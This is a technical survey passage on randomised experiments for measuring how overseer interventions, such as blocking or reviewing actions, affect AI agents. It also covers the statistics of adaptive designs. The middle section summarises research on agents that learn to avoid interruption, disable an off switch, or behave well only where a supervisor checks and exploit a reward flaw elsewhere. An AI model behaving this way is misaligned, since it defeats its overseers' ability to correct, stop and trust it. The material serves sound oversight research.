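Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more to form a habit than late ones, despite being further from the outcome. This would fit the decline in the short-term effect, but all three intervals include zero. The estimates are also implausibly large. If the effects added up, the suggestions in the first five weeks would have raised the daily count by about 7,200 steps, when the long-term target was 10,000. Low precision is expected because the trial recorded only 37 distal outcomes, compared with thousands of half-hour step counts.

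The week-six count also reflects the suggestions people were still receiving that week. The analysis allows for this, but the result might have been different if the suggestions had stopped after week five.

### When a learning algorithm sets the probabilities

The decline in HeartSteps led to a second trial. Qian and colleagues describe how an algorithm in this trial lowered the probability of a suggestion for people who seemed to be responding less, in the hope that fewer suggestions would stop the decline.

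Oralytics and MiWaves also used reinforcement learning to set the probabilities. Oralytics sent dental patients prompts about brushing their teeth, with two decision points a day for 70 days. MiWaves sent messages to young adults who used cannabis, also twice a day at most, for 30 days. In both trials, the algorithm used a statistical model to predict the outcome with and without a message. It raised the probability of sending a message as the estimated chance that the message would help increased, but kept the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The Oralytics algorithm fitted one model to everyone's data, while the MiWaves model also allowed for differences between people.

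The bounds ensure positivity and limit the weight for any single decision to 5. Because of them, the program sometimes sends a message it predicts will be useless or withholds one it predicts will help. At either bound, the trial needs about 1.6 times as much data as it would with a probability of 0.5.

Comparing average outcomes with and without prompts is unreliable when the probability of prompting changes during a trial. Suppose the prompts have no effect, and people take 300 steps after each decision in the first half of a trial and 200 in the second, as their enthusiasm fades. If the algorithm lowers the probability of prompting from 0.5 to 0.2 halfway through, the average is 271 steps with a prompt and 238 without. The prompts seem to add 33 steps only because more of them came early. Weighting each outcome by the inverse of the logged probability of the action taken gives an average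 of 250 steps for both.

Weighting does not solve every problem. If the algorithm learns from everyone's data, one person's outcomes affect another's assignment probabilities, so participants are no longer independent and ordinary standard errors may be wrong. The excursion effect also becomes harder to interpret, because it describes a departure from the policy that the algorithm happened to learn, and the algorithm could learn a different policy in a second run of the same trial.

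When an algorithm updates itself during the trial, an update may also fail to run or may use incomplete data. The program needs a fallback, such as a fixed probability of 0.5, and has to log that probability whenever it uses it. Logging the model's version and inputs lets someone recalculate each probability later. For constant probabilities, Qian and colleagues suggest comparing what was recorded before the draw between points with and without a prompt. Here that comparison needs the weights, because a sound algorithm creates imbalances by design, and these should disappear after weighting.

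### From phone users to agents

For an overseer, the agent replaces the phone user, and blocking or reviewing an action replaces sending a prompt. Availability corresponds to eligibility for the random draw. Weighted and centred least squares does not require a correct model of the agent, which is useful when the history is a long transcript.

Several refinements of the design also suit oversight. Qian and colleagues describe trials that intervene with a higher probability at rare high-risk moments, so that enough interventions occur there. They also suggest treating a user's request for help as a decision point and randomising the response. A program can similarly randomise its response to an overseer's request. If the overseer can block, replace or review an action, the analyst can compare each option with doing nothing. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic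 Skills* (2026) uses a version of the excursion effect for more than two options.

The choice of outcome needs more care. A half-hour step count measures walking directly, if incompletely, but an agent can act correctly for a few turns after a blocked action and still fail the task. It may also retry the blocked action later, just as a person who walks after a prompt may walk less in the evening. A short-term outcome gives many more measurements, so it is worth using if evidence shows that it predicts the final result. Otherwise the experiment needs enough complete episodes to measure the final result directly.

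The assumption of independent units is also harder to defend for reinforcement learning agents. One phone user rarely affects another, so a trial with 40 people has 40 separate trajectories. An agent's episodes can also be treated as separate trajectories if the agent is fully trained and each episode starts afresh. But if the agent learns from one episode to the next, an intervention can affect all later episodes. Ten thousand decision points may then belong to a single trajectory, and the experiment needs several separately trained agents to show how far the result generalises.

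## What the agent learns from being overridden, from 2016

An agent that is still learning may change its behaviour in response to interventions. If an overseer stops a robot whenever it nears a staircase, the robot may learn to avoid stairs, or to approach them where the overseer can't see it. An intervention on one decision then affects later decisions, which violates the assumption of no interference between them. How an agent reacts depends largely on its learning algorithm.

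### A robot that stops going outside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considered the boxes outside more important. Removing the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce another bias, so it is not a safe remedy.

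Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. At history $h$, the agent acts according to

$$\theta_t\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \{1-\theta_t\, I(h)\}\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi$ is its usual policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is a substitute, such as backing away from a cliff. $I(h)$ is between 0 and 1 and indicates whether the history calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a stop button. $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption goes ahead, so pressing the button doesn't always work. This is a randomised control action that follows a request, although its purpose was to protect the agent's learning and not to measure anything.

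The randomness is necessary because an agent that is always interrupted at the cliff never learns what its own actions do there. An analyst needs positivity for much the same reason. But an operator also wants the stop button to work, so Orseau and Armstrong let $\theta_t$ rise towards 1. One of their schedules is $1 - c/\log t$, where the constant $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, an interruption goes ahead with probability 0.86 after 1,000 steps and 0.93 after a million.

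"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, under some schedule of interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, both update the value in the same way:

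$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\{r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The algorithms differ only in which next action, $a'$, they use in the update. Q-learning uses the action with the highest stored value in $s'$, even if a different action is taken, while Sarsa uses the action that is taken, which may be the overseer's.

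Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an environment with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 or move to the second and earn 1. In the second state, the agent's best action earns 1, but an interruption forces it to take one that earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions go ahead at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays in the first state, where no interruption can happen. Q-learning learns the value of 2 and keeps moving.

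Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. In "Safe Sarsa", the next action $a'$ used in the update is newly sampled from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer forced a different action.

These results apply in the limit of endless training, in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. In a real training run, interruptions still change which situations an agent has experienced, even if it uses Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

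### Four learning rules under one supervisor

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the problem. Their model adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual description of an environment. This function gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because it can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor that tests the agent in one place before letting it act in another.

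They compared four learning rules:

- **Reward maximisation** searches for the policy with the highest total reward. They used an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps what works.
- **Q-learning** ignores the supervisor, because $P_A$ does not appear in the equation that it solves.
- **Virtual Sarsa** draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. It converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
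- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that took place. If it converges, it allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

In the test environment, the agent first chooses between a simulation and reality, and a random error sends it to the other one 10% of the time. It can then complete its task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent receives a reward of −3.

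Langlois and Everitt trained 100 agents with each rule, and every agent with the same rule learned the same policy. The last two columns follow from the rewards and the 10% error:

| Learning rule | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Episodes with an exploit in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0% |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0% |
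| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 0% |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 90% |

An agent that behaved well in both places would get a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy gets more by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their agents keep trying the exploit openly and so reveal the flaw.

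Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In a second environment, an agent could disable its off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later actions mostly random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while agents trained with the other two rules did the opposite. The result can also depend on which action the training data record. If Q-learning is trained on the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place, the effect of the whisky looks like part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid it. By the same reasoning, if an overseer replaces an action but the data record the one the agent proposed, even a Q-learning agent will adapt to the overseer.

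Both papers study small environments where the agent can store a value for every state and action. Developers now commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that earned more reward. Langlois and Everitt tested an early policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an overseer that mostly carried out actions the policy considered improbable. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for the three rules that ignored the overseer and +0.55 for the evolution strategy. It therefore neither ignored the overrides nor learned to use them, and the researchers left explaining its behaviour precisely to future work. An experimenter who uses a modern training method should measure how the agent adapts rather than infer it from the Q-learning results.

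### Three effects and what to randomise

In the supervised environment, two reasonable measures of the supervisor's effect differ by 90 percentage points. An agent trained without the supervisor exploits the flaw in reality in 90% of episodes. If an operator then turns the supervisor on without further training, the rate falls to 0%, because the agent also exploits the flaw in simulation. If the evolution strategy trains the agent under the supervisor from the start, the rate is 90% again, so the measured effect is zero.

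An experimenter therefore has to decide which effect to measure before choosing what to randomise:

| Effect | What stays the same | What each draw decides |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of one intervention | The agent | Whether to intervene at one decision point |
| Effect within an episode | The agent at the start of each episode | The intervention policy for one episode |
| Effect on the trained agent | The learning algorithm and the tasks | The intervention policy for one training run |

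To measure the effect within an episode, the experimenter has to start every episode from the same saved copy of the agent, so that nothing it learns carries over.

Randomising single decisions during training still gives a valid estimate of the immediate effect, but the estimate is an average over successive versions of the agent and covers only the situations that the agent still enters. In the warehouse, randomising shutdowns would measure how much is lost when the robot is shut down outside in the rain, but it would miss the larger loss from a robot trained with Sarsa no longer going out at all.

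### Carryover in numbers

Carryover can also arise without learning, if an intervention changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose each intervention lowers the chance of failure at the current step by 3 percentage points and raises it at the next step by 2, perhaps because the agent has to redo some work. Always intervening then lowers the failure rate by $3 - 2 = 1$ percentage point compared with never intervening.

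If a fair coin decides separately at each step whether to intervene, steps with and without an intervention are equally likely to follow an earlier intervention. The delayed harm therefore affects both groups equally and cancels out, so the comparison gives −3, the correct immediate effect. An operator who took this as the benefit of permanent oversight would overestimate that benefit threefold.

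The experimenter can instead make one draw for each block of five steps. At the first step of a block, the previous assignment is unrelated to the current one, so the difference is −3. At the other four, the two assignments are the same and the difference is −1. The average is $(-3 - 4)/5 = -1.4$, and leaving out the first step of each block gives −1.

The table compares this with a carryover that fades gradually, adding 1 point at the next step, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The total is again 2 points, so the true difference between always and never intervening is still −1:

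| Design | Carryover lasts one step | Carryover halves at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, on and off | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| Separate draw at each step | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Blocks of 5 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Blocks of 5, first step dropped | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Blocks of 20, first 5 steps dropped | −1.0 | −1.01 |

Strict alternation does worst because every step without an intervention suffers the after-effect of the one before it.

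The smaller effect also takes much more data to detect. If about 10% of steps end in failure and the steps are otherwise independent, it takes about 3,100 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate effect of −3. Detecting the effect of −1 in blocks of five, excluding the first steps, takes about 35,000.

### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment switches an intervention on and off for a whole system. It suits an agent that works continuously, such as one that looks after a server for weeks and has no separate episodes to randomise. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to studies around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows, one of which left out the data right after each switch. Ride-hailing companies now use switchbacks to test prices on a whole city, because drivers with different prices would compete with one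 another.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that carryover lasts at most $m$ steps. An outcome is then informative about permanent intervention if the current step and the $m$ before it all had an intervention, and about no intervention if none of them did. Their estimator weights these outcomes by the inverse of the probability of such a run:

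$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_{t-m}=\dots=A_t=1\}}{\Pr(A_{t-m}=\dots=A_t=1)} - \frac{\mathbf 1\{A_{t-m}=\dots=A_t=0\}}{\Pr(A_{t-m}=\dots=A_t=0)}\right].$$

It is unbiased if carryover really ends within $m$ steps. If the analyst wrongly assumes $m=0$ in the numerical example, it returns −3.

The variance depends on how often the program draws, because frequent draws make long runs of the same assignment rare and infrequent draws leave few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the design that minimises the variance under the worst possible pattern of outcomes. The best design uses a fair coin and draws once every $m$ steps, except that the first and last blocks last $2m$ steps. For 12 steps and $m=2$, the program draws at steps 1, 5, 7 and 9.

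With this design, a run of $m+1$ steps never spans more than two blocks, so no weight exceeds 4. If carryover lasted nine steps and the program drew at every step, each usable outcome would have a weight of 1,024, as in the earlier experiment with ten decisions. When carryover lasts one step, as in the example, the best design draws at almost every step. Blocks of five would have a worst-case variance about 1.8 times as large, but they waste less data, so they may be better when conditions are steady.

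Bojinov and colleagues also describe an exact test that works with a single trajectory. The analyst redraws the whole sequence of assignments many times and recalculates the estimate each time, keeping the observed outcomes fixed. If interventions had no effect at any step, the original estimate should be typical of the recalculated ones.

### When carryover never quite ends

Hu and Wager drop the assumption of a fixed end. In their model, the influence of an assignment fades by at least a constant factor per step, like the halving carryover above. They use blocks of length $l$, drop the first $b$ steps of each and compare the averages of the rest. This leaves a bias from carryover of at most

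$$\frac{4\Lambda}{1-e^{-1/t_{\text{mix}}}}\cdot\frac{e^{-b/t_{\text{mix}}}}{l-b},$$

plus a term that becomes negligible with many blocks. $\Lambda$ is a bound on the average outcome, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how slowly the system forgets. Dropping more steps therefore reduces the bias exponentially. The variance mainly depends on the number of blocks, so longer blocks make the estimate noisier for the same amount of data.

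Dropping steps can cause a different bias if the effect of intervening varies over time and happens to be unusual in the dropped steps. Hu and Wager found that, without any assumption about this variation, it is best to drop nothing and use long blocks. The error then shrinks only with the cube root of the experiment's length, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. If the effect is stable enough, dropping steps reduces this to a little over a hundred times as much data.

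A corrected estimator reaches this faster rate even if the effect varies. When the coin gives two neighbouring blocks the same assignment, nothing switches, so the first steps of the later block are usable. The estimator keeps these steps and counts them about twice, to make up for those it drops after switches. In blocks of five with one step dropped, it uses 90% of the data instead of 80%.

Few experimenters know how fast carryover fades. Hu and Wager recommend choosing $l$ and $b$ case by case, with a mix of real experiments and simulations. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses earlier experiments to compare designs in this way. The best design used blocks of random length, on average twice as long as the existing fixed-length blocks, and had a 33% lower mean squared error.

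Hu and Wager's model excludes effects that persist or accumulate, and learning usually produces such effects. If an agent learns from its first overrides to avoid the supervisor, turning the supervisor off for a few hundred steps does not restore the original agent. A switchback experiment can therefore measure carryover through the environment, but not the effect on a trained agent.

### Comparing long-run values

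Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, proposed a way to use a separate draw at each step and still estimate the difference between always and never intervening. Their estimator is called difference-in-Q. It replaces the immediate outcome with a long-run value,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}(Y_k-\bar Y)\,\middle|\,S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right],$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average outcome in the experiment. This is the total by which current and future outcomes differ from the average if the program assigns $a$ now and continues with its usual random draws. The estimate is the average of $Q$ over steps with an intervention minus its average over steps without one. In the example with a one-step carryover, an intervention changes the total by −3 now and +2 at the next step, so the estimator gives exactly −1.

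It is usually only approximate, as in this simple example. Suppose an agent is either on track or stuck, and the outcome is the share of steps at which it is stuck. At each step on track, it gets stuck with probability 0.2 without an intervention and 0.1 with one. Once stuck, it recovers with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the overseer does. The agent is stuck 50% of the time if the overseer never intervenes and 33.3% of the time if the overseer always does, so the true effect is −16.7 percentage points.

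In an experiment with a fair coin, comparing immediate outcomes would show no effect, because an intervention only changes the next state. The difference-in-Q calculation takes three steps:

1. The probability of getting stuck averages 0.15, so the agent is on track for $0.2/(0.15+0.2)=57.1\%$ of the steps.
2. Being stuck now instead of on track leads to $1/(0.15+0.2)=2.86$ more stuck steps in total.
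3. An intervention on track avoids $0.1\times2.86=0.286$ stuck steps. Averaged over all steps, this is $0.571\times0.286$, or 16.3 points.

The estimate of −16.3 is close to the true effect. The small error arises because the calculation values a stuck state by what follows when the coin decides whether to intervene, rather than when the intervention is permanent. With a stronger intervention, which lowers the probability of getting stuck from 0.4 to 0.05, the estimate is −38.8 points and the true effect is −46.7.

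*Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) summarises the general result that the bias of difference-in-Q is of second order in the size of the intervention, so it shrinks much faster than the effect as the intervention gets smaller. The bias of the simple comparison can be as large as the effect. Farias, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, report biases this large in experiments at the video platform Douyin, where creators compete for viewers' attention.

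Weighting whole trajectories would remove the bias. But according to *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, difference-in-Q can have exponentially smaller variance, because it evaluates the policy that produced the data and so doesn't need to multiply weights together.

*Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) applies a related idea to units that affect one another, as agents might if they edit the same database. If each of $N$ units has $d$ neighbours and the interference has strength $\delta$, the trade-off is:

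| Estimator | Bias grows with | Variance grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $d\delta$ | $1/N$ |
| Differences in neighbours | $d^2\delta^2$ | at most $d^4/N$ |
| Inverse probability weighting | none | $2^d/N$ |

Difference-in-Q requires the analyst to observe the full state, as Hu and Wager point out, whereas a switchback does not. For a language-model agent with a long transcript, the analyst needs a model to estimate $Q$, and any error in that model adds to the bias. A switchback is probably safer if the agent works continuously and carryover fades within a reasonable time. If the agent is learning, its parameters are also part of the state and may never return to earlier values, so neither method can replace separate training runs.

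### Randomising whole training runs

To measure the effect on the trained agent, an experimenter can start several training runs from scratch and randomly assign an intervention policy to each. Runs that share no data or environment cannot affect one another. Everything the agent learns from the interventions is part of the outcome, so the analysis doesn't need to model the state or assume how carryover fades. The difference in mean outcomes between policies is an unbiased estimate of the effect. The experimenter should test the trained agents both with and without the overseer, because an agent may come to rely on being corrected.

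The disadvantage is that each run counts as one observation. Suppose the failure rates of agents trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points between two intervention policies with 80% probability then takes about 14 runs, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 280. Testing each agent on more episodes gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate but does not reduce the variation between runs.

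Langlois and Everitt could do 100 runs of 10 million steps for each learning rule because their environment had only three states. Saunders and colleagues also compared whole runs, in Atari games, to show the effect of human blocking. For a large language model, even 14 full runs may be impractical.

A design that uses less compute starts all runs from one partly trained agent and randomises only the rest of the training. This removes the variation from early training, so fewer runs may be enough. The design measures the effect of introducing the interventions to that particular agent at that stage, which may be smaller than the effect of having them from the start if the agent's behaviour has already become hard to change.

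## Choosing assignment probabilities when withholding has a cost, from 2019

If an overseer's interventions work, an experiment that withholds some of them causes failures. Withholding more of them gives a more precise estimate but does more harm. Methods published since 2019 let an experimenter change the assignment probabilities as results come in, or stop early, and still draw valid conclusions. Where even one withheld intervention would be unacceptable, other designs can answer part of the question.

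### What a withheld intervention buys

Take 1,000 risky points like those in the running example, where the agent fails 60% of the time without an intervention and 30% with one. The program withholds each intervention with probability $q$. A failure rate $m$ estimated from $k$ points has a variance of $m(1-m)/k$. With $n$ points in total, about $n(1-q)$ have an intervention and $nq$ do not. The variances of the two estimated rates add up, so the standard error of the effect is

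$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{n(1-q)} + \frac{0.6\times 0.4}{nq}}.$$

Each withheld intervention causes 0.3 extra failures on average, or $0.3\,nq$ in total. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting the true effect of −30 points at the 5% significance level.

| Share withheld | Interventions withheld | Standard error (points) | Extra failures | Chance of detection |
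|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3.0 | 150 | over 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 5.1 | 30 | over 99% |
| 2.2% | 22 | 10.5 | 7 | 81% |
| 1% | 10 | 15.6 | 3 | 49% |

When $q$ is small, nearly all the error comes from the few points without an intervention, and the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.24/(nq)}$. Precision then depends almost entirely on the number of interventions withheld, not the share. Withholding 1% at 10,000 points gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and causes 30 extra failures, almost the same as withholding 10% at 1,000 points. A lower share spreads the harm over a longer period, which is useful mainly if the experimenter can stop early.

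Detecting a small effect causes more extra failures than detecting a large one. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$, the program has to withhold about $7.85\times0.24/d^2$ interventions, each of which causes $d$ extra failures. The total is about $1.9/d$ extra failures, or 6 for an effect of 30 points, 19 for 10 points and 63 for 3 points.

In this example, a 50% share is hard to defend because it causes 120 more failures than 10%, and both designs are almost certain to detect the effect. The choice among lower shares depends on how harmful a failure is and what the operator will do with the result. Suppose the operator plans to end expensive human reviews at 10,000 future risky points unless there is evidence that they help. Ending them would cause 3,000 failures, so seven failures during the experiment are a small harm by comparison. If the operator would keep the reviews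 whatever the result, even three failures are too many.

This calculation uses the true effect, which nobody knows beforehand, so a planner should also work out the harm for the largest plausible effect. Changing the probabilities during an experiment doesn't remove the ethical problem. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) argues that such adaptive experiments must follow the same ethical guidelines as classic randomised ones.

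An operator can also set a budget of withheld interventions and spread it over the eligible points. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a health trial that budgeted messages this way and made random draws only when a person had been sitting too long.

### Designing the logging policy

Douglas and colleagues looked for the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate of a policy value by inverse probability weighting. Let $\pi(a)$ and $g(a)$ be the probabilities of option $a$ under the target and logging policies at one history, and let $\mu(a)$ be the chance that this option produces an outcome coded as 1. A single weighted outcome then has a variance of

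$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\mu(a)}{g(a)} - \Bigl(\sum_a \pi(a)\mu(a)\Bigr)^2.$$

The logging policy affects only the first sum. The sum is smallest when $\pi(a)^2\mu(a)/g(a)^2$ is the same for every option, so the best choice is

$$g(a) \propto \pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}.$$

An option should therefore get more data if the target policy chooses it often, or if it often produces a 1. The frequency of 1s matters because a 1 with a large weight can distort the estimate, whereas a 0 stays 0 whatever its weight.

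In one example, one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the target policy picks the better option only 10% of the time. The best logging policy picks that option 25% of the time. This gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy, and raises the success rate during the experiment from 18% to 30%.

The formula requires the designer to know both the target policy and the success rates. A designer who knows only the target policy minimises the largest possible error by running that policy, and one who knows neither does so by giving every option the same probability. Uniform randomisation therefore protects against the worst case, but it is seldom the best design for someone who knows more.

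To evaluate several target policies with the same data, the designer replaces $\pi(a)$ with the square root of the average of $\pi(a)^2$ across those policies. Suppose an operator wants to evaluate two policies, always intervening and never intervening, at the 1,000 risky points. With successes coded as 1, the formula gives an intervention probability of 0.57, which leads to 429 failures. With failures coded as 1, it gives 0.41, which leads to 476. A fair coin would lead to 450. With an accurate outcome model, the best probability would be about 0.48 under either coding.

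A well-chosen logging policy helps most when there are many options. In the simulation with 10,000 items described earlier, the target policy picked equally from the ten best. Douglas and colleagues compared uniform logging with a logging policy that picked equally from the ten items with the highest estimated rewards, where the estimates contained errors. Logging 1,000 observations with the second policy gave an estimate as accurate as logging 100,000 uniformly. An overseer with two options has much less to gain, because flipping a fair coin already selects each option half the time.

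If the guessed success rates are too noisy, the "optimal" logging policy can give a less accurate estimate than running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each guess towards the average. If the errors in the guesses vary as much as the true rates do, each guess should move halfway there.

These results apply to a single decision and to estimating a policy's value, not the effect of intervening. If the target policy is always to intervene, the best logging policy is also always to intervene, and the resulting data can't be used to estimate what intervening achieves. For an agent with many decision points, the best probability at one point also depends on how it changes later decision points, which the formula ignores.

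The formula doesn't account for the harm from failures during the experiment either. Douglas and colleagues describe related work that sets a minimum average outcome and looks for the most informative policy that meets it. At the risky points, where always intervening leads to 300 failures, a limit of 330 failures would let the program withhold at most 10% of the interventions.

### Why intervals fail when probabilities respond to outcomes

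An experimenter who doesn't know the failure rates can start with a fair coin and then favour the option that seems to work better. In simulations by Alves and colleagues, adaptive policies did better than fixed ones when the best option varied with the situation, but otherwise added little. Adapting can reduce harm during an experiment, but it makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show the problem with a two-stage experiment. A fair coin assigns two options in the first half, and the option with the better average gets 90% of the second half. Suppose a program does this at 400 points where the agent fails 50% of the time whether or not the program intervenes. About 100 points in the first half have an intervention, and by chance 45 or 55 of these might end in failure,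 while the group without intervention has exactly 50:

| First half, with intervention | Second half, with intervention | Overall failure rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 failures in 100 | 90 in 180 | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| 55 failures in 100 | 10 in 20 | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Average of the two cases | | 51.2% | 50.0% |

The plain average is biased because the program collects plenty of new data to correct the error after a lucky start, but little after an unlucky one. Inverse probability weighting removes the bias. However, the second half contributes a standard error of about 2 points to the weighted estimate after the lucky start and nearly 8 after the unlucky one. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, whereas the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors assumes a single bell curve. Hadad and colleagues found that this problem remains even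 in very large experiments.

The problem is worst when the two options are about equally good. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that if one option is clearly better, several common adaptive algorithms settle on predictable probabilities, and the ordinary confidence interval becomes accurate in large samples. If there is no difference, the probabilities keep depending on chance results early in the experiment, so an analyst is too likely to report an effect that doesn't exist. Small effects cause a similar problem in any experiment of realistic size.

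### Two ways to repair the interval

Zhang and colleagues change the probabilities only between batches. Within a batch of $n$ points, every assignment has the same probability, so the difference in means $\hat\Delta_k$ for batch $k$ is an ordinary randomised comparison. They divide each difference by its own standard error before combining the $B$ batches:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\sqrt{\frac{N_{1k}N_{0k}}{n\sigma^2}}\;(\hat\Delta_k - \Delta).$$

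$N_{1k}$ and $N_{0k}$ are the numbers of points with and without an intervention in the batch, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcomes around their means. The 95% interval contains every effect $\Delta$ for which $Z$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Dividing first gives each batch the same influence on the spread of $Z$, whatever probability the program chose for that batch.

The method needs fairly large batches and probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1. It also assumes that $\sigma^2$ is the same for both options, which is only roughly true of failure rates (0.21 and 0.24 at the risky points). But the comparison stays fair if the agent's tasks change between batches, for example by getting harder, because both groups in a batch face the same change.

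Hadad and colleagues instead change how much each point counts. They start from the augmented score for the mean outcome with an intervention,

$$D_t = r_t + \frac{A_t}{e_t}(Y_t - r_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the current assignment probability and $r_t$ is a prediction based only on earlier data. If the prediction is good, the variance of $D_t$ is approximately the variance of the outcome divided by $e_t$. They then average the scores with weights $h_t$:

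$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{\sum_t h_t D_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The simplest choice is $h_t = \sqrt{e_t}$. Each term then contributes variance proportional to $h_t^2/e_t = 1$, so chance results early on no longer determine the spread of the weighted sum. The analyst estimates the mean without an intervention in the same way and takes the difference. In the paper's simulations, a more elaborate set of weights gave narrower intervals, with roughly the right coverage even when one option had only about 50 observations.

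This repair requires logged probabilities and a sample size fixed in advance. The probabilities may shrink towards zero, but must do so slowly enough that each option keeps getting new data. The outcomes must come from the same distribution throughout, so the method suits a trained agent better than one that is still learning. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* gives valid confidence intervals for experiments whose probabilities depend on both the current situation and past results, as they usually do when an overseer reacts to risk.

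In simulations with batches of 25 points, Zhang and colleagues found their batched method more reliable than the method of Hadad and colleagues below about 300 points in total. From 500 points, the Hadad method was also reliable and slightly better at detecting effects. The batched method still kept false positives at the intended rate when the baseline changed between batches.

### Stopping early

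The surest way to limit the harm is to stop withholding interventions as soon as the answer is clear. With ordinary confidence intervals, however, checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no effect and the analyst checks after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check. Extending an inconclusive experiment causes the same problem, because the sample size then depends on the results.

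A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t, U_t]$, one after each observation, that all contain the true value $\theta$ at once with the stated probability:

$$\Pr(L_t \le \theta \le U_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 95\%.$$

A confidence sequence remains valid even if the experimenter checks the results at any time and stops for any reason, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single $t$ chosen beforehand.

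Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, build such sequences from a betting game. To test whether a failure rate could be as low as $\nu$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each outcome. The outcome then multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(w_tY_t - \nu),$$

where $w_t$ is the usual weight, the target probability divided by the logging probability. If the true rate is $\nu$, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The analyst therefore rules out $\nu$ once it does.

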